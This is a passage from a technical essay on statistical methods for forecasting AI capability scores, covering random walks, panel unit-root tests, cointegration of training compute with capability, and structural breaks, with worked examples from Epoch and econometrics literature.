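The same calculation works for real scores. Epoch's July 2026 edition has 12 models that set a new record, from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). Their releases are unevenly spaced, so we can let the variance of a shock grow in proportion to the gap between releases. The time from the first release to the last, in years, then replaces $m$ in the formula. The drift is 15.3 points a year, and the shocks over a full year have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The table shows 90% prediction intervals for the best score.

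| Forecast date | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 167 to 172 | 165 to 179 |
| 1 January 2028 | 179 to 186 | 174 to 200 |

Epoch's published interval for January 2027, from 166 to 176, is wider than the first and narrower than the second. By 2028 the random walk's interval is almost four times as wide as the line's.

Successive changes in the frontier scores have a correlation of −0.5, which weakly favours a fixed line over a random walk. Around a fixed line, a score that is high by chance raises one change and lowers the next, so the expected correlation is −0.5. In a random walk of this length, it is about −0.1. However, with only 11 changes, the standard error is about 0.3. Measurement error would also produce a negative correlation, even if true capability follows a random walk, because overestimating one model raises one change and lowers the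 next.

### Pooling the errors of 53 technologies

Series this short are common in research on technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. They considered most of the series "much too short" for unit-root tests; many had only 15 or 20 points. Instead of testing, they assumed that the logarithm of every technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, and checked whether forecast errors were as large as that assumption implies.

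Each technology has its own drift and its own $K$. Farmer and Lafond estimated both from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then moved forward a year and repeated the procedure, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. To put errors for technologies as different as milk and DNA sequencing on the same scale, they divided each error by the estimated $K$ and by $\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}$. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors follow one Student-t distribution.

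The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock carry over into the next:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}.$$

A value of $\theta=0.63$ matched the errors at nearly all horizons. The individual series suggested a lower value, about 0.25 on average, but with that value the errors were larger than the model predicted. Since Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, it may also be compensating for other problems, such as drifts that change over time. They also used the full series to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done.

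The results still support random walks over fixed lines for technology costs. Trend lines fitted to a similar dataset in an earlier study gave less accurate short-term forecasts on average. Using more years of past data improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest window Farmer and Lafond report in their main test. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose natural logarithm of cost falls by 0.5 a year has a $K$ of about 0.40, which could serve as a first guess when a series is too short to estimate $K$.

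The carry-over also affects the uncertainty of AI forecasts. With $\theta=0.63$, the forecast in the invented quarterly example has a standard deviation of 10.5 points instead of 8.0. But part of the positive correlation in the cost data may come from averaging costs over each year, and release scores aren't averaged that way. Measurement error would make $\theta$ negative, and with $\theta=-0.4$ the standard deviation is 5.3 points. A forecaster should check the 0.63 on AI data before using it.

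In 2018, Lafond, Farmer and colleagues extended the method to experience curves, which predict costs from cumulative production instead of time. No published study seems to have pooled the errors of AI capability forecasts in the same way. Benchmarks would be better units than developers, because there are dozens of them. Each benchmark would need logit scores at regular dates over several years, but most saturate sooner. The same models also set the records on many benchmarks, so dozens of series would contain far fewer independent errors.

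*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides related evidence from models that don't change. It tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions, drawn from sources such as scientific abstracts and patents, and treated each model's accuracy by year or month as a series. The latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years. The error also grew steadily with the age of the score, so the changes in accuracy lasted, though a slow trend would produce the same pattern. In the monthly data, exponential smoothing, which averages recent scores and gives the newest the most weight, did better than the last score alone, as one would expect from a drifting series measured with noise. These results come from testing the same models on newer questions, so they don't show how shocks carry over from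 one release to the next.

### Why two rising series correlate

A random walk can also seem related to series it has nothing to do with. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated 50-point random walks and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The usual test at the 5% level should give about five false positives, but it gave 76. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, it gave 96. When they used random walks plus independent noise, which resemble a capability measured with error, they still got 64 false positives with one predictor. According to the software company Estima, Yule had noticed the problem in 1926 with random walks made by flipping coins.

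The test fails because it assumes that the errors around the regression line are independent. If the two series are unrelated, the errors drift just as the series do, and 50 points contain far less information than 50 independent observations. Granger and Newbold calculated that the coefficient would have to be 11.2 standard errors from zero, rather than the usual 2, to count as significant.

Their random walks had no drift, while most AI series rise year after year. Suppose the invented developer's score is trend-stationary and gains 3.5 points a quarter. Over nine quarters, the trend adds $3.5^2\times60/9=81.7$ to the score's variance and the noise adds 4. If another series rises as steadily, such as the number of electric cars on the road, its correlation with the score will be about $81.7/85.7=0.95$. Training compute would correlate just as highly, whether or not it caused the gains.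 The close relation between Ho and colleagues' capability scores and METR's time horizons is also partly due to this effect, although there are better reasons to expect the two to be related.

Subtracting a fitted line from each series removes the shared trend, but two random walks still wander afterward and can appear related. Granger and Newbold recommend regressing changes on changes, which reduced the false positives in their simulations from 76 to 8. They also cite a regression of British consumption on money and spending from 1947 to 1962, which had a corrected $R^2$ of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

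Differencing makes AI scores noisier. If scores have independent errors of 2 points, the change between two scores has an error of 2.8 points, while the average gain in a quarter is 3.5 points. That noise could easily hide a real effect of compute. Changes also contain little information about whether two series stay together in the long run, which cointegration methods are designed to test.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because much of its information comes from comparing large and small models released in the same period. An analyst who regressed each developer's best score on its largest training run over time would lack this protection.

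### Testing a whole panel

Unit-root tests start from a regression of each change on the previous level. For developer $j$ it is

$$\Delta y_{jt}=a_j+b_jt+\phi_jy_{j,t-1}+e_{jt}.$$

If $\phi_j$ is zero, the level has no effect on the next change and the series has a unit root. If $\phi_j$ is −0.2, a fifth of any distance from the trend disappears each quarter. The test statistic is the estimate of $\phi_j$ divided by its standard error. It needs special critical values because the estimate tends to be negative even when the series has a unit root.

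The test by Levin, Lin and Chu pools all the developers and estimates a single $\phi$, so its alternative to a unit root is that every series returns to its trend at the same rate. SAS's *The PANEL Procedure* shows the regression, which includes each series' earlier changes to absorb short-run correlation. Im, Pesaran and Shin run a separate regression for each developer and average the test statistics, so each developer can have its own $\phi_j$. If the developers are independent, the chance variation in the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so a tendency to return to trend that is too weak to detect in one series may be detectable across many.

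Both tests need a reasonable number of periods. *Reflections on "Testing for Unit Roots in Heterogeneous Panels"* (Im, Pesaran and Shin, 2023) explains that the basic version of the Im-Pesaran-Shin test requires more than six periods when each series has its own trend. The Levin-Lin-Chu test requires the number of periods to be large compared with the number of units.

Pesaran (2012), in *On the interpretation of panel unit root tests*, explains that a rejection is evidence that a statistically significant proportion of the units are stationary, but doesn't imply that all of them are. Suppose three of eight developers follow a steady line because they copy published methods on a regular schedule, while the other five drift. The test may reject, but an analyst who then used the narrow interval for one of the drifting developers would be far too confident. If the series are fairly long, Pesaran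 recommends also reporting the share of units whose own tests reject. With only ten releases, those individual tests would be almost useless.

Failing to reject the hypothesis of a unit root doesn't establish that there is one. According to Stata's *xtunitroot*, the Hadri test instead tests the hypothesis that every series is stationary or trend-stationary. In a small panel, both kinds of test may well fail to reject, leaving it unclear whether the series have unit roots.

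### Shocks that developers share

The gain from pooling depends on the developers' shocks being independent. *Cross-sectional dependence* is correlation between units at the same date, and it can arise among AI developers in several ways. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, its rivals soon trained their own. Many developers buy the same chips, so a new generation or a delivery delay affects them together. Some also train on the outputs of a rival's model, so they share in its progress a little later.

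If every pair of developers has shocks with correlation $r$, then $N$ developers are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones when the analyst averages over them. With $r=0.5$, five developers are worth 1.7 and twenty are worth 1.9. A test that assumes independence would treat the same event as confirmation from many separate sources.

Im and colleagues report that, in simulations, subtracting the industry average at each date didn't work in general as a remedy. It fails when developers respond differently to a shared shock. A new chip, for instance, helps a company that can afford 100,000 of them more than one that can afford 1,000. Pesaran's later test, CIPS, instead adds two terms to each developer's regression: the previous average score across all developers and the latest change in that average. Each developer gets its own coefficients for the shared movement, and the test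 averages the resulting statistics as before.

The CIPS unit root test works well in simulations with one shared factor but gives misleading error rates with more than one. Chips and training methods would probably count as two factors. Pesaran, Smith and Yamagata extended the test to several factors by adding the averages of other variables that respond to the same shocks. In an AI panel, those variables could be compute or research spending, if developers disclosed them.

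Ten scores give nine changes, and the basic CIPS regression with a trend estimates five coefficients, which leaves four degrees of freedom. The test also requires scores for all developers on the same dates, so an analyst would have to estimate scores between releases.

### Using the last score as a predictor

A forecaster may want to estimate how persistent shocks are, and not just test whether they last forever. The usual model includes the previous score:

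$$y_{jt}=a_j+\rho\,y_{j,t-1}+e_{jt}.$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is the share of a deviation that remains one period later. With fixed effects, the estimate of $\rho$ is too low, an error called Nickell bias after the economist Stephen Nickell. Fixed effects subtract each developer's average score, which includes later scores. A high error $e_{jt}$ raises this average and makes the previous score look low in comparison. After the subtraction, high scores therefore tend to follow low ones, even when the original scores have no such tendency.

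For a large number of developers with $T$ steps each, the bias is roughly

$$-\frac{1+\rho}{T-1}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and $T=6$, the approximate bias is $-1.8/5=-0.36$, so the estimate is about 0.44. The exact formula in Phillips and Sul (2007), *Bias in dynamic panel estimation with fixed effects*, also gives −0.36. With $\rho=0.8$, a developer 5 points above its usual level would still be about 2 points above that level after four quarters, but the biased estimate implies 0.2. Adding more developers doesn't reduce the bias, which depends on the length of each series.

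The model above has no trend, and a model of AI scores needs one. Phillips and Sul show that giving each unit its own trend roughly doubles the bias. In one example, with $T=3$ and a true $\rho$ of 0.9, the estimate settles at −0.50, so strong persistence looks like a tendency to reverse. When units share shocks, the estimate also varies randomly from panel to panel, however many units there are.

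Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond proposed a remedy in 1991. It takes differences to remove the constants $a_j$:

$$\Delta y_{jt}=\rho\,\Delta y_{j,t-1}+\Delta e_{jt}.$$

The predictor and the error now both contain $e_{j,t-1}$, so ordinary regression is still biased. Arellano and Bond use scores from two or more periods earlier as *instruments*, variables that help predict $\Delta y_{j,t-1}$ but are unrelated to $\Delta e_{jt}$. The tutorial *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* explains that this method requires errors that are uncorrelated over time and past scores that are unrelated to future shocks. Successive releases that share a base model would violate the first condition.

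The method also needs many units. Ten scores per developer produce up to 36 instruments, far too many for a panel of five developers. If $\rho$ is close to 1, which is the case that matters most here, past levels barely predict later changes, so the instruments are weak. Another approach estimates Nickell's bias and subtracts it. PanelBox's *Nickell Bias & LSDVC Correction* recommends this for panels with few units, but the correction still needs a reasonable first estimate of $\rho$.

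### Ten releases per developer

Phillips and Sul's formulas suggest that a typical AI panel could reveal little about whether scores have a unit root. Ten evenly spaced quarterly scores per developer give nine steps ($T=9$). With a true unit root ($\rho=1$) and a separate trend for each developer, the bias is $-7.5/(T+2)=-0.68$, so the average estimate of $\rho$ is 0.32. The same regression gives 0.27 on average if $\rho$ is really 0.8, and 0.12 if it is 0.5. With five independent developers, the standard error is about 0.17, larger than the 0.05 gap between the average estimates for $\rho=1$ and $\rho=0.8$.

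The next table shows roughly how often a test based on this estimate would correctly reject a unit root, when the test has a 5% chance of rejecting one that is present. The figures are calculated as if the estimate were normally distributed.

| Developers | Half of each shock fades per quarter | A fifth fades per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 20 | 75% | 12% |

These are favourable conditions. If developers' shocks had a correlation of 0.5, the panel of twenty would contain less information than the table's panel of five. Release dates are also irregular. A random walk's shocks would have 14 times as much variance over the longest gap between OpenAI's records as over the shortest, but a single coefficient on "the previous release" applies equally to both. Measurement error makes a drifting series look as if it returns to its trend, and a lasting break in the trend can make a stationary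 series look as if it has a unit root.

Using every release instead of only the record-setting ones would add scores without lengthening the history. A test's ability to detect fading shocks depends mainly on how many times shocks could have faded over that history, and two or three years allow few repetitions if fading takes a year. No unit-root test has useful power on such data. A forecaster does better to publish the intervals for both assumptions, that shocks fade and that they persist, and to give the wider one more weight for horizons beyond a year. Farmer and Lafond's pooled forecast errors for technology costs support this weighting, since they grew with the horizon roughly as they would under a random walk.

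## Cointegration: do compute and capability move together?

The prices of wheat in two cities may both wander for decades without returning to a fixed line, but the difference between them keeps returning to its usual level because traders buy where wheat is cheap and sell where it is expensive. Economists call such series *cointegrated*. If training compute and capability are cointegrated, a forecaster who knows a developer's compute plans can predict its models' scores even though both series drift.

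### Engle and Granger's two steps

Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, developed the method for series that have a unit root but whose changes are stationary. Let $y_t$ be a developer's capability score and $x_t$ the logarithm of its training compute. The two are cointegrated if some slope $\beta$ makes the gap

$$z_t=y_t-a-\beta x_t$$

stationary. Engle and Granger found such a relation between consumption and income, and between short-term and long-term interest rates, but not between wages and prices.

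The first step is an ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$, which estimates $a$ and $\beta$. This kind of regression produces false relationships between unrelated random walks. But if the series are cointegrated, it estimates $\beta$ unusually well, because any wrong slope leaves some of the drift in the gap. Four times as much data cuts the error in $\beta$ to about a quarter, rather than to half as in most regressions. In short series the estimate can still be badly biased.

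To find out whether the relation is real, the analyst runs a unit-root test on the estimated gaps. This test needs stricter critical values than a test on an ordinary series. Because the regression slope is fitted to make the gaps as small as possible, they tend to look stationary even when they are not.

If the test rejects a unit root, the second step is to estimate the *error-correction equation*:

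$$\Delta y_t=c+\delta\,\Delta x_t-\alpha z_{t-1}+e_t.$$

The coefficient $\delta$ is the immediate effect of a change in compute, and $\alpha$ is the share of the previous gap that closes each period. For example, let a tenfold increase in compute be worth 9 points in the long run, with no immediate effect and $\alpha=0.3$ a quarter. A developer that has just expanded its compute tenfold is then 9 points below the score its compute should support. After $n$ quarters, $0.7^n$ of the gap remains, so half is gone when

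$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.7}=1.9.$$

The developer gains 2.7 points from the expansion in the first quarter and 6.8 points within a year.

Engle and Granger proved that cointegrated series always have an error-correction form, in which at least one of the series responds to the gap. That series could be compute rather than capability. If a surprisingly good model attracts money for more chips, compute catches up with the scores, and a forecaster who assumed that only scores adjust would wrongly expect progress to slow. The proof also means that regressing changes on changes leaves out useful information when series are cointegrated, because it ignores the gap.

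### Panels of developers

Several tests combine the evidence from many developers. Chihwa Kao's test gives each developer its own constant but assumes that compute has the same long-run effect on every developer's scores and that all gaps close at the same rate. Peter Pedroni's tests let each developer have its own slope and, if necessary, its own time trend. Both Kao and Pedroni test the gaps for a unit root. Joakim Westerlund instead tests whether $\alpha$ is zero in the error-correction equation. Two of his four statistics test for adjustment in at least one developer, and the other two test for adjustment in the panel as a whole. Westerlund also uses resampling to allow for shocks that developers share.

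A forecast needs estimates of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ as well as a test. The *pooled mean group* estimator, which Pesaran, Shin and Smith published in 1999, gives all units the same long-run slope but separate short-run behaviour:

$$\Delta y_{jt}=c_j+\delta_j\,\Delta x_{jt}-\alpha_j\,(y_{j,t-1}-\beta x_{j,t-1})+e_{jt}.$$

This suits AI developers if extra compute eventually produces the same capability gain for all of them but some learn to use it sooner. If the eventual gain is 9 points, as in the example, a developer that closes half of its remaining gap each quarter gains 8.4 points in a year, and one that closes a tenth gains 3.1.

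The common slope is estimated from the whole panel, but each developer's constant, immediate effect and adjustment speed are estimated from its own data. A developer with ten quarterly scores has nine changes for estimating those three coefficients. Nickell bias also makes the estimated adjustment speeds too high in series this short. The smaller of the two applications in the 1999 paper covered ten Asian economies over 17 years.

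### Research spending and productivity across countries

Economists have used these methods to study how much research spending raises productivity, a question much like the one about compute. In *International R&D Spillovers*, Coe and Helpman (1993) used data on 22 countries from 1971 to 1990. They related the logarithm of each country's productivity to its own research capital (accumulated research spending after depreciation) and to that of its trading partners. They gave each country its own constant.

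Both kinds of research had large effects. About a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners. The 1995 version, *International R&D spillovers*, reports that foreign research helped more in countries more open to trade.

All of these series rise over time, and the statistical theory for such panels was still undeveloped. In 1999 Kao, Min-Hsien Chiang and Bangtian Chen re-estimated the relation on the same data. They were concerned that productivity shocks may also affect research spending, for instance because a productive economy can afford more of it. Ordinary regression then gives biased slopes and misleading standard errors, and adding countries doesn't solve the problem. Their preferred method, dynamic least squares, absorbs this feedback by adding past, current and future changes in research capital to the regression. With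 it, domestic research still raised productivity, but the effect of foreign research was no longer statistically significant.

*International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2009) later applied newer panel cointegration methods to data up to 2004 and again found that both domestic and foreign research mattered, even after accounting for education. It also found that the size of the effects depended on institutions such as patent protection.

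AI developers benefit from each other's research too, so an analyst might add rivals' compute to the regression as the counterpart of foreign research. Its effect would be even harder to estimate than the effect of foreign research was for countries, because the total compute of a developer's rivals rises almost steadily over time, and the regression could hardly distinguish spillovers from general progress. Dynamic least squares also uses up data quickly. With one past and one future change in compute, ten quarters of data leave seven usable ones, from which the analyst would have to estimate a constant, a trend and three short-run coefficients for each developer.

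### Compute, time and better methods

Consumption and income may keep the same relation for decades, but the relation between compute and capability shifts every year as methods improve. Engle and Granger's definition would require one combination of the two series to remove both their drift and their trends. A looser definition, which *Largevars* (2025) uses, lets the analyst subtract a trend from the combination first. For AI developers this gives

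$$C_{jt}=a_j+k\ln F_{jt}+\lambda t+z_{jt},$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute and $\lambda$ is the yearly gain from better methods at constant compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\lambda/k}$ each year.

Ho and colleagues fitted almost this equation in an appendix, using ordinary least squares and no developer constants. They estimated that each year methods add 0.37 capability units and make compute about 20 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 7 to 40). Their main estimate of the efficiency gain is only about sixfold a year.

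For the main estimate, Ho and colleagues instead took $k$ from three model families (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Methods are constant within a family, so the slope reflects compute alone. It averaged 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score, and the remainder grew by 0.297 units a year. This gives an efficiency gain of $e^{0.297/0.168}=5.9$ times a year.

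Replacing 0.297 with the regression's 0.37 explains part of the gap between 6 and 20, raising the result from 6 to 9. The rest comes from the slope on compute, which must be about 0.12 in the regression to give a factor of 20.

That slope is hard to estimate because compute and time rise together. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, its logarithm rises by 1.61, and a total gain of 0.55 units a year implies only that $1.61k+\lambda=0.55$. Many pairs of $k$ and $\lambda$ satisfy this. The table shows the split for three slopes, including one that Ho and colleagues estimated by fitting a line to all models with known compute and ignoring time. Gains are in capability units a year.

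| Source of slope | $k$ | Gain from compute | Gain from methods | Efficiency gain from this split | Published efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with time trend | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20× | 20× |
| Llama families | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5× | 6× |
| All models, ignoring time | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4× | 2.7× to 3.5× |

The simple equation comes close to reproducing all the published estimates, so most of their disagreement comes from $k$. Ignoring time makes the slope too high, because later models have both more compute and better methods. Including time probably makes it too low, because the regression then relies on differences in compute between models of about the same age, and errors in the compute figures obscure those differences. Mertens and colleagues relied on similar comparisons, but with far more models.

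The family-based slope is the most defensible of the three, but it is far from precise, and each family has only four models. The slopes are 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which imply efficiency gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Since the slope varies this much within one company, the pooled mean group assumption that all developers share a slope may be wrong.

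As long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a forecaster can ignore the problem, because every row of the table predicts the same 0.55 units. The predictions differ once compute growth slows. If compute stopped growing, the three slopes would predict gains of 0.20 to 0.36 units a year, or roughly 5 to 9 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues also tried to avoid relying on the slope by looking for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times less compute each year, with a median of about 10. The method is unreliable over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

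### What the compute figures leave out

Part of the problem with GPT-5 and Grok 4 is that reasoning models also use compute when they answer, so training compute no longer accounts for everything that goes into a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 ECI points from a large reasoning budget alone. At a slope of 0.168, a developer would have to triple training compute to get the same gain.

Developers also spend compute on *post-training*, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason. Some of this compute produces training data for other models. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs, but developers often don't disclose distillation. For example, Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case some of GPT-4.5's compute contributed to o3's score. Including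 the distilled models lowered their main estimate only slightly, from 6× to 5× per year.

These omissions matter for cointegration because a missing input that drifts makes the gap drift too. Let the true relation be

$$C_t=a+k\ln F_t+m\ln R_t+\lambda t+z_t,$$

where $R$ is the compute a model uses to answer. An analyst who leaves out $R$ puts $m\ln R_t$ into the gap. If $\ln R$ rises steadily, the time trend absorbs it, and the analyst mistakes extra spending for better methods. If $\ln R$ follows a random walk, the test should find no cointegration between capability and training compute, even though all three series are closely related.

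A sudden change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can also end one stable relation and start another. *Bayesian Conditional Cointegration* (Bracegirdle and Barber, 2012) models relations that hold only for limited periods, because the classical two-step test can lead to wrong conclusions. Adding more kinds of compute means testing several series together, for which analysts usually replace Engle and Granger's method with a likelihood-ratio test. According to *Largevars*, this test tends to find cointegration too often in finite samples.

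Even basic training compute figures are missing for the newest closed models. The recent models with reliable figures are mostly open ones, whose developers publish the model's size and the amount of training data. A regression on complete cases would therefore describe open models in 2026 but closed ones in 2023. Filling the gaps from the industry's compute trend doesn't help, because the filled-in values depend only on the date and so can't separate compute from time. Estimating compute from a model's scores would be worse, because it would assume the relation the regression is supposed to test.

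### Can researchers replace compute?

Developers also use compute for experiments, alongside the work of their researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a small panel to estimate how easily one can replace the other. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind (now part of Google), Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Their regression is

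$$\ln\frac{K_{jt}}{H_{jt}}=c_j+\sigma\ln\frac{w_{jt}}{r_{jt}}+e_{jt},$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The coefficient $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, developers use $\sigma$% more compute per employee.

A value of $\sigma$ above 1 means researchers and compute are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. If both inputs start out equal and have equal weight, ten times as many researchers with no extra compute would raise research effort 4.6-fold with $\sigma=2.58$, but not at all with $\sigma=0$. The value of $\sigma$ therefore affects whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips.

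Whitfill and Wu's basic regression gives $\sigma=2.58$, with a standard error of 0.34. Their alternative assumes that useful experiments must grow with the size of the best models, so the relevant quantity is the number of large experiments a developer can run. This adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression, and $\sigma$ becomes −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They don't claim to know which version is right.

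The data can't settle the question, largely because of one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Since $\ln K=\ln K_{\text{train}}-\ln 3$, the added control variable differs from the compute term on the left-hand side only by a constant. It therefore cancels out the variation in compute, and the −0.10 estimate reflects only how the number of employees varied with relative wages.

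Whitfill and Wu treat the change in the coefficient as evidence against the basic version, because a correct model shouldn't be sensitive to an extra control. But this control contains part of the outcome, so adding it could change the coefficient even if the basic version were correct.

There are other reasons to doubt the estimate of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper while companies used more of it per employee, and these trends would be correlated even if companies had scaled up for unrelated reasons. Whitfill and Wu don't report a test of whether deviations from this relation are stationary. The estimate falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020, and to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) with a different calculation of compute prices. The latter is no evidence that researchers can easily replace compute, although Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. Standard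 errors clustered by company are also unreliable with only four companies.

The question therefore remains open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that limited experimental compute holds back progress, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in AI research to later work.

### The missing test, and the data it would need

No published study seems to have tested whether training compute and AI capability are cointegrated. The closest work, *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026), counts patents for AI, traditional robots and robots that use AI in each year from 1980 to 2018. It applies Engle and Granger's method to each pair of series in China, the US, Japan, South Korea and Europe, once with patents grouped by place of filing and once by the applicant's country.

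Patents for AI and for robots that use AI were cointegrated in China under both definitions, but under neither in the US. Guidetti and colleagues attribute the difference to closer coordination between the state, universities and companies in China, and to the more market-driven American system.

The pattern of results makes that explanation doubtful. In China, AI-using robots were cointegrated with both AI and traditional robots, but AI and traditional robots were not cointegrated with each other. That can't be true of the underlying series. If $y-ax$ and $x-bz$ are both stationary, then

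$$y-abz=(y-ax)+a(x-bz)$$

is stationary as well. At least one of the three Chinese results must be wrong, and the European results by place of filing contain a similar contradiction. With 39 yearly observations, the tests may simply have missed some relations. Guidetti and colleagues also found sudden changes in the patent series around 2010 and 2011, for which the standard cointegration test makes no allowance.

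Engle and Granger's simulations suggest roughly how much data a test on compute and capability would need. With 100 observations, their most powerful test detected cointegration 66% of the time when a fifth of the gap closed each period, but only 20% of the time when a tenth did. This chance depends mainly on the number of periods multiplied by the share of the gap that closes in each. If 30% of the gap closes each quarter, the test would need about 67 quarters, or 17 years, to have a 66% chance of detecting cointegration. Monthly data would hardly shorten this, because only about 11% of the gap would close each month. Developers also release too few major models to fill a monthly series.

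A panel would require a shorter time series, because the required length falls roughly with the square root of the number of independent developers. With twenty developers, about 15 quarters would be enough, which is not much more than the time since GPT-4. However, if their shocks have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty are equivalent to only about two independent developers, and the required length rises to 12 years. Including a separate time trend for each developer would increase it further.

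The panel would also need comparable figures for training, post-training and run-time compute, and some developers whose compute stopped growing while others' continued to rise. Without such differences in compute growth, even a long panel could show that capability and compute stay together around a trend, but not how much of the capability gain comes from compute. Until such data exist, a forecaster can take $k$ from model families trained with the same methods, try values from 0.12 to 0.20, and report how much the forecast changes if compute slows.

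## Structural breaks and the question of acceleration

If a developer's scores rise by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15, a single line fitted to all of them has the wrong slope for both periods. Economists call a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend a *structural break*. A forecaster who believes AI progress had one in 2024 will extrapolate only the newer, faster pace, and even a one-year forecast can then differ several-fold from one that assumes no break.

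### Four reasons for a score above the old line

A trend with a possible break at date $T$ is

$$y_t=a+bt+c\,D_t+d\,D_t(t-T)+e_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before $T$ and 1 from then on. The coefficient $c$ is a jump in level and $d$ is a change of slope. Smooth acceleration has no break date, and a curve such as $y_t=a+bt+gt^2$ can describe it. Scores can also move because the measuring instrument changes. A new test suite may shift or stretch the scale while the models stay the same.

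Suppose a developer's score is 5 points above its old trend line one year after a suspected break. If there was a single jump, the score will still be 5 points above the line two years after the break. If the slope changed, it will be 10 points above. If acceleration is smooth, so that the gap grows with the square of the elapsed time, it will be 20 points above. If a new test suite added the 5 points, the true gap is zero, and the analyst can check this by testing old models on the new suite.

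### Testing for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then fits a version that may change at the date, and compares the sums of squared errors, $R_0$ and $R_1$:

$$F=\frac{(R_0-R_1)/q}{R_1/(n-k)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the number of coefficients in the model with the break, and $q$ is the number of coefficients the break added. With one added coefficient and a long series, $F$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if there was no break.

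The break date has to be chosen without looking at the scores. Analysts single out 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, partly because scores rose afterward. Choosing the date this way amounts to searching the data for a break, even if nobody ran a formal search.

In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for searching over possible break dates. The analyst computes $F$ for every date in the middle of the sample, usually leaving out the first and last 15%, and keeps the largest value. Because the largest of many values is often high by chance, an analyst who still used 3.84 would find a false break about a third of the time. Andrews's table gave 8.85 as the 5% critical value for one coefficient, and his 2003 correction lowered it to 8.68.

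These tables assume predictors that don't trend, so they don't strictly apply to a line fitted against time. If the line may bend but not jump, neighbouring break dates give almost the same fit, so the search has fewer chances to find a false break. In that case, an approximation by Robert Davies gives a critical value of about 6.8 for a long, evenly spaced series searched from its 10th to its 90th percentile.

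In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the break dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether one more break improves the fit enough. The computation is fast because it fits each possible segment only once, and a series of 17 scores has 136 segments of two or more points. But a line fits any two points perfectly, so 17 scores can hardly support more than one or two breaks.

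Perron showed in 1989 why ignoring a break also distorts unit-root tests. If scores stay close to a trend that bends upward once, a single straight line leaves them above it at both ends and below it in the middle. Those deviations last for years, so they look like the drift of a random walk. Earlier researchers had rejected a unit root for only one of 14 long American economic series. Perron allowed for a break at the 1929 crash and rejected it for 11. But he had picked the date with hindsight, and when Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the date from the data, the evidence against a unit root was weaker. A forecaster who ignored a break in AI scores would mistake one event for a steady stream of lasting shocks, and would project the average of the old and new rates of improvement.

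### Breaks in a panel

Data from several developers provide more information about a structural break than data from one, if all the developers' trends break on the same date. Suppose quarterly scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new training method raises every developer's score by 3 points. For one developer, the change from one quarter to the next has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the jump is barely larger than one standard error. Averaged over ten developers, the jump is 3.4 standard errors. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between developers, the ten provide only as much information as 1.8 independent developers, and the jump is 1.4 standard errors.

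Developers may also adopt a new method at different times. The table compares the score of each developer's first reasoning model with the developer's best earlier score, using the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's ECI.

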